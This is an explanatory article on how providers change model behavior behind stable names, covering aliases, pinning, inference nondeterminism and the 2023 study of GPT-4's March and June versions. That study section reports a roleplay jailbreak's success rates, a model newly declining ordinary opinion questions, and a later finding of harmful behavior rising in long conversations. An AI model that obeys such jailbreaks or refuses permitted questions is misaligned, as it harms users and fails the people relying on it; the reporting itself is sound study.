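# Silent updates behind stable model names, and how users can detect changes in behavior

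## What stands behind a model name

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Companies offer these models under names such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers can write software that sends requests to a company's API (application programming interface), at an address called an endpoint, with the model's name in each request. People can also use a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT. In both cases, the user knows the model's name and sees its answers, but the company can change much of what produces those answers without changing the name.

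A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights with its own identifier. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot and can later point to another. The serving stack is everything between a request and its answer except the weights: added instructions, routing, safety filters, sampling settings, software and hardware.

A silent update is a change to the weights or serving stack behind a model name that the provider did not tell users about when it took effect. Behavioral drift is a lasting change in the answers a named service gives to the same inputs, whatever its cause. A silent update may cause little drift, as when a provider replaces its chips and the answers stay much the same, and an update announced weeks ahead can cause a great deal. Users can observe only the drift, and they have to distinguish it from the ordinary variation in a model's answers.

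### One request, step by step

When a developer's program sends a question to a model, the provider first looks up the model's name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" identifies a single snapshot, whereas the older alias "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. When a provider repoints an alias, the developer's code does not change.

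Many developers also reach models through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to whoever runs the model and has its own rules for translating settings. On 22 June 2026, OpenRouter, a large gateway, began forwarding a reasoning effort setting to Anthropic for Claude 4.6 and newer models. It had previously ignored the setting, so a program that was already sending it could start getting different answers under the same model name. OpenRouter posted a notice, but developers who missed it could detect the change only from the answers.

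The model also receives a system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the user's text. API callers write their own, but in a chat product the provider writes it and can change it at any time. Such a change can have large effects on behavior even though the model's weights stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. The official explanations were rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Chat products may also add earlier conversation, stored memories, retrieved documents and a list of tools. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a user who retypes the same question has not repeated the same request if any of this differs.

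A router then selects the machines that handle the request and, in some services, the model. API callers have a little control over this. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, lists settings for the region and for a faster mode. Callers can't see the rest of the process. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider might switch to a lighter model at peak hours or, to save money, serve a quantized copy, whose weights are stored at lower numerical precision. They give no evidence that any particular company does either.

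Safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for forbidden material, can stop a request before the model writes anything. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe refusals that show API users a category, such as "bio". Developers can also choose in advance to have a substitute model try the request if the first one declines for policy reasons. But users can't see the classifier's threshold. If the provider tightens it, requests that used to pass begin to fail, and the new refusals look like the old ones.

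The weights then turn the assembled text into a score for every possible next piece of text. A provider can swap in retrained weights or compress the existing ones, and a user could not detect either change from a single answer.

The sampling code then uses the scores to pick words, and a provider can change that code too. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from three models already on the market, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark. For Sonnet 4.6 the watermark may be missing when the caller changes the sampling settings, which suggests that it works by influencing word choice, though the notes don't explain the mechanism. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing identifier, but it counts sampling logic, the router and the classifiers as infrastructure that can change. It advises customers that an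 infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable identifier starts to behave unexpectedly. The watermark was announced, so it was not a silent update, but it shows that a provider can change how a model's text is produced without changing the model's name.

Last, a filter may act on the output. Anthropic's service can refuse a request after part of the answer has arrived. It also withholds the text of Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning unless the caller asks for a summary. The user sees that the answer stops or the reasoning is missing, and has to guess which rule caused it.

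An API caller sets the model name, the system prompt, the tools, the maximum length and some other settings. The caller can send an identical request next month and, if the answers differ, rule out the request as the cause. The user of a chat product controls only the typed words and perhaps a choice from a menu. The provider sets nearly everything else, so the user cannot hold the request constant, let alone the model.

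### Tokens, logprobs and temperature

A model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token i in the vocabulary, the logit z_i, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" with a logit of 2.0 and "no" with a logit of 1.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so about 73 of a hundred identical requests will begin with "yes". At T = 0.5 the split widens to 0.88 and 0.12, and at T = 2 it narrows to 0.62 and 0.38. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), which in this example is always "yes".

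A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at T = 1. In the example, the logprobs are −0.31 and −1.31. Some APIs return logprobs, which are much more useful than the generated text for detecting changes in a model. Suppose a small update lowers the logit of "yes" from 2.0 to 1.9. Its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.71, which is too small a change to notice from a few answers, but the API directly returns the logprob, which moves from −0.31 to −0.34.

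Setting the temperature to zero was for years the obvious way to make a model repeat its output, but many current models no longer support it. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, requested temperature 0 from fourteen commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular route. Eight rejected the setting, and four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. That left only Claude Haiku 4.5, reached through two routes. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family do not support the setting either, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it without effect. OpenRouter likewise ignores it for Claude Opus 4.7, so a developer may wrongly believe that it is in effect.

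### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Most of the variation that people see is deliberate, since the software draws tokens at random at any temperature above zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were sent repeatedly to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the share of distinct outputs averaged 0.99 at temperature 0.7 and 0.24 at temperature 0. Sampling explains the difference, but the variation that remains at temperature 0 must have another cause. Providers know about this remaining variation, and Anthropic warned in its 2025 API reference that results at temperature 0.0 would not be fully deterministic.

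Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20. Working from left to right gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's logits are the result of an enormous number of additions, so they can also change with the order.

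Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute differences in summation order between identical requests to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines disputes this because the same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on the same chip, gave identical bits every time. It attributes the differences to batch size instead. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software sums in a different order depending on how many there are. The last digits of one user's logits therefore depend on traffic from other users.

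The experiments favor the batch explanation. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 to an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and got 80 different completions. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the software summed in the same order regardless of batch size, all thousand completions were identical. Suzuki tested the same fix on one server with eight senders at once. The output varied on 58 of 70 prompts without the fix, but was always identical to the byte with it. The fix increased running time by 18% in Suzuki's test.

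Rounding matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 token choices from a small model when it processed inputs one at a time and in batches of 32. The top choice differed in 62 of them (0.19%), and in all 62 the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so one flip can change the rest of an answer. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions before the researchers intervened.

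Hardware has similar effects. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on twelve configurations that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve configurations. On MATH500, another mathematics test, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation nearly disappeared on both tests. A provider could therefore change a model's test score by moving it to other machines, without changing its weights.

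Even many changed answers don't prove that a model has changed until someone has measured how much the service's answers vary without any update. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each of fourteen commercial deployments, five times a day on two days, asking whether documents for a medical device met a given requirement. All fourteen deployments produced different outputs for at least one repeated prompt, and the verdict changed at least once on twelve of them. With the same version and settings, Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs varied within a day on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own API but on only 2 through Amazon's Bedrock service, so the amount of variation depends on who serves the model as well as on its weights.

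One result looks more like a real change. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day, but its verdict differed between the two days on one prompt through one Google route and on two prompts through the other, even though its identifier stayed the same. A change on the provider's side would be expected to produce larger differences between days than within a day. However, Suzuki could not see whether Google had altered software, hardware or weights, and two days are too few to show that the shift was lasting.

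### Capability and behavior

Even a real change in a model's behavior does not necessarily mean that its capabilities have changed. A capability is something a model can do under suitable prompting, while behavior is what it does in response to a given prompt. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 essay prompted by a comparison of two GPT-4 versions, uses this distinction to explain why a service can seem to decline without becoming less able. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which no company repeats for an existing one. How it answers depends heavily on fine-tuning, a shorter and far cheaper round of further training that companies do regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. This division has become somewhat less clear since 2023, because developers now do much more training after pre-training and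 models gain new skills from it, but the difference in cost remains.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment shows that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned models on a single graphics card for 200 steps of 16 examples each, with a penalty for near-ties between the two leading tokens. The share of answers that differed between solo and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The models were tiny by commercial standards, but the side effect on accuracy is typical of fine-tuning, because it usually adjusts all of a model's weights and training in one domain can alter answers in others.

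This distinction may be little comfort to users. A prompt that took weeks to refine can stop working after an update, and software that relies on it then breaks, even if the model could still do the task with a new prompt.

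## Aliases, dated snapshots and what pinning guarantees

Developers can avoid some of this breakage by pinning a version, which means requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias so that a new release does not replace the model they use. The protection this gives depends on each provider's rules for its model names, some of which have changed recently.

### Names that move and names that stay

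Some OpenAI models have both an alias and a dated snapshot name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" as the snapshot behind "gpt-5.5", so developers can stay on that version by requesting the dated name. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI repointed five aliases for speech and video models to newer snapshots, and its *Changelog* listed the older snapshots for customers who still needed them.

The alias "chat-latest" is meant to point to different models over time. It lets developers try a current ChatGPT model through the API, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* recommends a different model for production software. OpenAI released the alias on 5 May 2026 and announced new versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Until June it pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but since August it has pointed to the latest model available to certain paying subscribers. A developer who used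 "chat-latest" all summer therefore got several models, the later ones from a different part of OpenAI's range.

Gateways can add their own alias to the provider's. OpenRouter's *GPT Chat Latest* (2026) describes a name that follows "chat-latest" automatically, so a request passes through two aliases before it reaches a snapshot. OpenRouter calls OpenAI's alias "stable", but the model behind that name can change.

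On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, customers name their own deployment of a model and put that name in the model field of each request. In the sample code in Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, the field contains "gpt-4o", but the comment beside it refers to a deployment of "0125-preview", a version of the older GPT-4 Turbo. The name in a customer's code therefore may not match the model being used, and whoever manages the deployment can change the model without changing the code.

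OpenAI's newest names are harder to classify. *GPT-5.6 Sol* and *GPT-6 Astra* each list a single undated name under the heading "Snapshots", so developers have no dated name to request instead. OpenAI calls "gpt-6-astra" the default snapshot, which suggests that it is fixed. But "gpt-5.5" has no date either, and it is an alias. OpenAI's description of Astra does not make clear whether "gpt-6-astra" would stay with the first version or move to the second if OpenAI released one.

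### What Anthropic's promise covers

Anthropic also dropped the dates from its model identifiers, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, but it explained that each new identifier still refers to one fixed snapshot. Identifiers for earlier models end in a date, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", with small differences in format on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

Some developers thought that Anthropic had ended pinning. A Hacker News user complained in a post titled "Tell HN: Anthropic no longer allows you to fix to specific model version", and blogs and aggregators repeated the claim. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 upgrade frustrates users with reduced capability*, a machine-written summary, combined it with complaints that Sonnet 4.6 formatted its answers more rigidly than Sonnet 4.5. Sharma, in *Anthropic Drops Model Version Pinning*, described a new policy that put users on the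 latest version by default. Lee (2026), in *Yesterday's AI vs. Today's AI?*, contrasted OpenAI's dated snapshots with what he called Anthropic's tier system, in which a name such as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" refers to a grade of model rather than a fixed version.

In its documentation, Anthropic calls the idea that dateless identifiers route to the latest version "a common misconception" and says that any updated model gets a new identifier. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic release notes*, had already reported that Anthropic would change the name "claude-3-haiku-20240307" if it updated that model. Lee's example is also wrong, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet predates the 4.6 generation and its identifier included a date.

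So the complaint was mistaken about the policy, but the confusion is understandable. The alias "claude-sonnet-4-5" has the same format as the snapshot "claude-sonnet-4-6". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also has an alias "sonnet", which Anthropic does point to the latest Sonnet model. Developers used to be able to tell from a date in the name that a version was meant to be fixed, but now they have to know the rule for each generation and product.

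Anthropic's pinning promise covers a model's weights and "configuration", a term Anthropic does not define, but not the serving infrastructure. Anthropic says that infrastructure updates occasionally produce "minor differences" in behavior, but it does not limit how large the differences can be or promise to announce them. Pinning a Claude model therefore does not guarantee that its answers will stay the same. The promise applies to model identifiers but not to the older aliases, and it lasts for "the lifetime of that ID", so it ends when Anthropic retires the model.

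OpenAI makes a broader claim, that snapshots keep "performance and behavior" consistent, with no exception for the serving stack. But its changelog shows that behavior can change under a fixed name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Few customers would object to such a fix, but it made their test results from the first three days out of date.

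### The Gemini preview that changed under its date

A dated name guarantees little unless the provider has promised to keep it fixed. On 6 May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06". In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google product manager Kilpatrick (2025) wrote that the previous version, 03-25, "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Developers who had requested the March model by its date now received the May model. Kilpatrick presented this as a convenience, since they could use the improved model without doing anything.

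Google announced the redirect the day it happened, so it was not strictly a silent update, but a customer could easily miss it. Willison (2025) reports in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that he released a new version of his software to support the May name before reading far enough to learn that the March name now led to the same model. He objected to a clearly dated name suddenly pointing to a new model.

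Other developers argued about it in a Google forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. One reported that requests used to take 20 seconds and now took more than five minutes. Another said the new model used up its output allowance on reasoning, which broke the application. According to the thread, Aider, which runs a coding benchmark, had found a mistake in its published cost figures for the March model and could no longer rerun the test to correct them.

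Google's defenders in the thread pointed out that these were preview models, which its documentation said could change or disappear without notice. The original poster accepted that but argued that a date identifies one version, so Google should either keep that version or withdraw the name. Google was within its rights under the terms as both sides described them, but the critics had the better argument about the name, because a date that can refer to a later model gives developers false information. One developer would have preferred the endpoint to go offline, since an error is obvious immediately, while a redirect can take hours to track down. According to the thread's title, Google formally responded after eight days.

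The redirect apparently did not reach every route at the same time. On 7 May, a developer reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that the free experimental 03-25 endpoint still identified itself as the March model. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, another forum user said the redirect did not apply on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. If both were right, a result labeled "Gemini 2.5 Pro, 03-25" in May 2025 could have come from either model, depending on the route.

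### What the response reveals

Developers could confirm the Gemini redirect because Google's responses include the model's version. One developer requested the March name and posted the response, whose "model_version" field contained "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06". A program can catch such a redirect on the first call by comparing this field with the name it requested.

OpenAI returns a similar field, which *Create chat completion* defines as the model used for the response. The field is useful when it reports the snapshot behind an alias, but it adds little when the name has no date. In OpenAI's example, a request for "gpt-6-astra" returns the same name. The provider also fills in the field itself, so the field would stay the same if a company changed the weights and kept the identifier.

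Anthropic has a lookup service that accepts a model identifier or alias and returns the model's unique identifier and release date. A developer can save the result for an alias each day and compare it with the previous one to see when the alias starts pointing to a different model.

For a time OpenAI also offered a signal for changes in the systems that run its models. In November 2023 it introduced "seed", a setting intended to make the random choice of tokens repeatable, and a response field called "system_fingerprint". OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explained that if the fingerprint was different, outputs might differ because OpenAI had changed its systems. In principle, a developer could detect these changes by saving the fingerprint with every answer and comparing them.

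In practice the fingerprint was hard to interpret. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer sent "gpt-3.5-turbo" four requests and got one fingerprint three times and another once. The dated snapshot "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125" returned the same two fingerprints in the same proportion. This is consistent with the alias pointing to the snapshot, but it also shows that OpenAI was running at least two configurations at once. A new fingerprint could therefore mean that OpenAI had updated the system or that the request had gone to a different group of machines. Some models returned no fingerprint. In *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*, a developer who had pinned that snapshot in February 2024 got back its name and an empty fingerprint field.

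OpenAI now marks both the seed setting and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning it is retiring them, and its sample response from GPT-6 Astra has no fingerprint. A user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found no seed setting in OpenAI's newer Responses API. A response can still show which service tier handled the request, such as the standard one or a faster, more expensive one, but it doesn't identify the software behind that tier. The tier may also differ from the one the developer asked for. Customers have lost the only field that OpenAI designed to reveal changes in the serving stack, although it never worked well.

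### How a pin ends

A pinned snapshot is available only until the provider shuts it down. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, such as those for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It emails customers who are actively using a model and may sell some of them dedicated capacity to keep using the model after the shutdown date.

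Snapshots last for different lengths of time. Lee used "gpt-4-0613", from June 2023, as his example of a version that customers could return to at any time. Two weeks before his post, OpenAI had announced that it would shut that snapshot down on 23 October 2026, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. It would still have been available for more than three years, whereas Google's May 2025 preview was due to last about six weeks.

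Once a provider shuts down a model, requests to it normally fail. Make, which sells automation software, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automated process using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would stop working on that date. Providers usually suggest a replacement, but not always. When OpenAI announced the end of its Sora 2 video models, it listed no replacement for either the aliases or the dated snapshots.

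### One application over a year

Suppose a company runs a voice assistant on OpenAI's small speech model throughout 2026. It can request the alias "gpt-realtime-mini" or one of two snapshots, dated 15 December 2025 and 6 October 2025. The dates below come from OpenAI's changelog and deprecation notices.

| Date | Alias | December snapshot | October snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | October model answers | December model answers | October model answers |
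| 13 January | Switches to the December model | No change | No change |
| 22 April | No change | No change | OpenAI announces retirement |
| 20 July | OpenAI announces retirement of the model family | OpenAI announces retirement of the model family | Three days remain |
| 23 July | No change | No change | Requests fail |
| 20 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown | Scheduled shutdown | Already shut down |

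With the alias, the assistant starts to behave differently on 13 January without any change to the company's code. The company could have tested the new snapshot from 15 December, but only if someone noticed its release and understood that the alias would probably move. After the January switch, the alias points to the December snapshot for the rest of the year.

With the December snapshot, the weights stay the same all year, and the company has six months to plan for the shutdown in January. With the October snapshot, the assistant avoids the switch in January but stops working on 23 July unless the company acts. OpenAI recommends a newer model, "gpt-realtime-2.1-mini", as the replacement but released it on 6 July, which leaves 17 days for testing. The company could move to the December snapshot instead, but it would have to move again within six months, so pinning would have postponed January's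 change by half a year and added a second migration.

None of the three names pins the serving stack. If the assistant began to answer differently in March, the company could rule out a new snapshot as the cause, assuming OpenAI followed its naming rules, but not new software or hardware.

### What pinning costs

The most direct drawback of pinning is that developers miss fixes. OpenAI said that the December speech snapshots improved reliability and voice quality, but the company with the October snapshot didn't get those improvements until July. Kilpatrick said that the May version of Gemini made fewer errors in function calling, which is how a model sends requests to other software. Developers would have missed that improvement if they had been able to stay on the March version.

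Fixes to the serving stack can reach pinned customers automatically. When OpenAI corrected a small image-encoder bug in GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it told customers they did not need to do anything. Pinned customers therefore do not receive retrained weights, whether better or worse, but can still receive changes to the software around them.

Users can also pin the version of Claude Code itself, and a user who writes as arknill described both effects there. He stayed on version 2.1.109 from 15 April 2026, which spared him a bug that began with version 2.1.111. But his version already had a different bug, which lasted until 21 April. He concluded that pinning worked, because Anthropic had shipped changes to behavior without notice. His case supports testing a version before pinning it, since pinning also preserves its faults.

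Pinned models can also cost more. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, but $4 and $20 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol under promotional pricing that began in August 2026.

The longer a company stays on one snapshot, the larger the change when it switches. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving "gpt-4-0613", so a company still on that snapshot has to adapt to three years of changes at once. It may also have to do more than replace the model name in its code. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't accept a custom temperature or return logprobs, so software that relies on either needs rewriting.

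An alias spreads these changes out and needs less attention, which suits an informal tool whose users read every answer and can ignore an odd one. Pinning makes more sense when other software depends on the exact form of the answers, or when a researcher wants to compare results over several months. But pinning is worthwhile only if someone keeps a set of test prompts and runs them on the replacement before the old snapshot is retired. Otherwise, the company learns how the new model behaves only after its users do, as it would have with the alias.

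## The 2023 study of GPT-4's March and June versions

As long as a provider keeps an old snapshot available alongside its replacement, outsiders can send both the same questions and measure what the update changed. The best-known such comparison appeared in July 2023, when many ChatGPT users already believed that GPT-4 had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, and found both large improvements and large declines. One decline made headlines, including in Fortune, where Confino (2023) wrote in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple ...* that ChatGPT's success rate on a math problem had dropped from 98% to 2%.

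The study compared snapshots that OpenAI had published under their own names, so it did not uncover a hidden change. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced the June snapshots on 13 June and scheduled the aliases "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo", which OpenAI called "stable model names", to switch to them on 27 June. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, a developer who used "gpt-4" and did nothing went that day from the March behavior to the June behavior, the change that the study measured.

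This was not a silent update, because OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and explained how to stay on the March versions. But in the announcement OpenAI described only improvements and did not warn developers that GPT-4 might stop showing its reasoning or decline questions it used to answer. On 20 July, the day after Confino's article, OpenAI added a note saying that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have worsened. It also postponed the shutdown of the March snapshots from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest, and promised not to change pinned models in ways that affect their outputs.

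The results apply to the API. Chen and colleagues used the default system prompt, but ChatGPT has its own, so its users may have seen larger or smaller changes.

### Eight tasks, two versions of each model

For each task, Chen and colleagues sent both versions of a model the same prompts at temperature 0.1 to limit the randomness in the answers. They recorded the length of each response and a score that depended on the task. The score was the share of correct answers for math and a medical licensing exam, and the share of questions the model answered for sensitive questions and opinion polls. The table gives the results for six of the eight tasks and for a variant of the sensitive questions that used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

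| Measure (number of questions, where stated) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct (1,000) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, correct (500) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered (100) | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Same questions with a jailbreak, answered (100) | 78.0% | 31.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
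| Opinion questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% | 22.1% | Almost all | 2 points higher |
| Questions needing several sources, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | Not stated | Almost 9 points lower |
| Code accepted as written (50) | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |

The paper's text and results table give different figures for two of the prime-number results. For GPT-3.5 in March, the text gives an accuracy of 49.6% and the table gives 56.8%. For GPT-4 in June, the text gives 51.1% and the table gives 49.6%. The breakdown of GPT-4's answers supports 51.1%, though either figure is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

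GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often changed in opposite directions. GPT-4 became worse at both math tasks, while GPT-3.5 became better at them. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive and opinion questions, while GPT-3.5 answered slightly more. On questions that need several sources, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 declined. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

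The happy-number task shows most clearly how GPT-4 changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short interval and was prompted to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The March version wrote out the steps and averaged 2,163.5 characters per response. The June version averaged 10.0 characters and usually just answered that there was one happy number.

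When Chen and colleagues left out the request for steps, the two versions scored about the same, 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. Asking for steps raised the March score by 56.6 points and the June score by only 3.2. Most of GPT-4's drop therefore came from the June version no longer reasoning in writing when asked. With GPT-3.5, by contrast, asking for steps lowered the March score by 1.6 points and raised the June score by 20.6.

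On the sensitive questions, June GPT-4 refused more often and gave less explanation. Its average response shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, often little more than an apology. The jailbreak, a prompt to play an amoral, unfiltered chatbot in a story, worked much less often on June GPT-4 but almost as often as before on GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, though they could not see what OpenAI had changed. The same caution may explain the opinion poll results. When asked about America's future importance, June GPT-4 replied that it had no personal opinions. A company that used GPT-4 to simulate survey respondents would have lost most of its data after the switch to the June version.

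### Counting changed answers

A score can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. To measure this, Chen and colleagues extracted the final answer from each response and calculated the mismatch, the share of questions on which two versions disagreed:

mismatch = (1/n) Σ_i [a_i ≠ b_i]

Here a_i and b_i are the two versions' final answers to question i, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Differences in wording or reasoning do not count.

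GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% from wrong to right, and any others went from one wrong option to another. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the update hardly affected GPT-3.5 on this exam.

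Random variation accounts for part of any mismatch between versions. Chen and colleagues measured it on the opinion polls by running each GPT-3.5 version twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while answers differed between the March and June versions on 27%. Randomness can therefore explain only a small part of the 27%.

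Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these reruns the closest published counterpart of a null test, in which two samples from the same model should show no difference. Kaplan adds that the study does not report how small a change it could have detected, and that later studies of deployed models have the same gap. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

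The study gives rerun rates only for the opinion polls. The missing rates hardly matter for a drop from 97.6% to 22.1%, but they matter for the small changes. GPT-3.5's rise from 2% to 8% on sensitive questions amounts to six questions, and the paper doesn't show how many answers would have changed in a rerun. Both models also gained about 2 points on a set of 467 visual puzzles. The paper again contradicts itself on these results. According to the text, the two versions gave identical output on more than 90% of the puzzles, but according to a figure caption, more than 60% of the outputs changed.

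### When formatting decides the score

Chen and colleagues tested the models' programming on the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. They chose recent problems so that the models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training. The prompt asked for "the code only", and they submitted each response unedited to the website's judge, which runs the code against tests. The judge accepted 26 of the March version's 50 answers and only 5 of the June version's.

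The June version had put formatting marks before and after its code. In a chat window these marks display the code in a box, but they cause errors in Python. Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code and submitted the answers again. March GPT-4 still passed 26, since it had added nothing, but June GPT-4 now passed 35. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's answers that worked as delivered therefore fell from 52% to 10%, while the share with correct code rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-3.5 fell from 22% to 2% as delivered, but rose from 46% to 48% with the extra text removed.

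The first version of the paper reported only the drop. In the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct, so the newer model's attempt to be more helpful counted against it. In the blog post *ChatGPT Getting Dumber*, Durner calls the research "junk science" and credits the programmer Simon Boehm with fixing the scoring script before the researchers revised their paper.

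The objection was right about GPT-4's ability to write code, which did not decline. It may have improved, but a gain of nine problems out of 50 is modest evidence. The drop was still real for users whose programs passed GPT-4's answers straight to Python. Such a program would have succeeded on 26 problems before the update and 5 after it. Its owner could have fixed it with a few lines of code, but only after finding out what was wrong.

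GPT-4's largest improvement was also mostly about format. Chen and colleagues used an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions from a set called HotpotQA. The agent came from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building software around language models, and it expects each of the model's messages to follow a fixed pattern. When asked whether two people were Democrats or Republicans, March GPT-4 correctly worked out that both were Democrats, but it didn't follow the pattern, and the agent returned an error message. Failures like this help explain March GPT-4's score of 1.2%, which barely measures whether the model could answer the questions. Readers who dismiss the drop in the coding score as a formatting problem have the same reason to be wary of the rise to 37.8%.

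In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question about each of 200 paper abstracts and told it to answer in square brackets. Its compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version still put its answer in brackets but capitalized the first letter, which the researchers scored as a failure. The change is trivial for most purposes, but a program that looks for "[yes]" may not recognize "[Yes]".

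### The argument about prime numbers

The headline figures came from a test in which every number was prime. In the first version of the study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and it labeled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. A model that labels every number prime would score 100% on this test and one that labels every number composite would score 0%, without either checking whether the numbers are prime. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, both would score 50%.

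To find out which kind of change had occurred, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the updates had only changed which answer each model gave by default. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that GPT-4 might have seen fewer primes and more composites in its fine-tuning after March.

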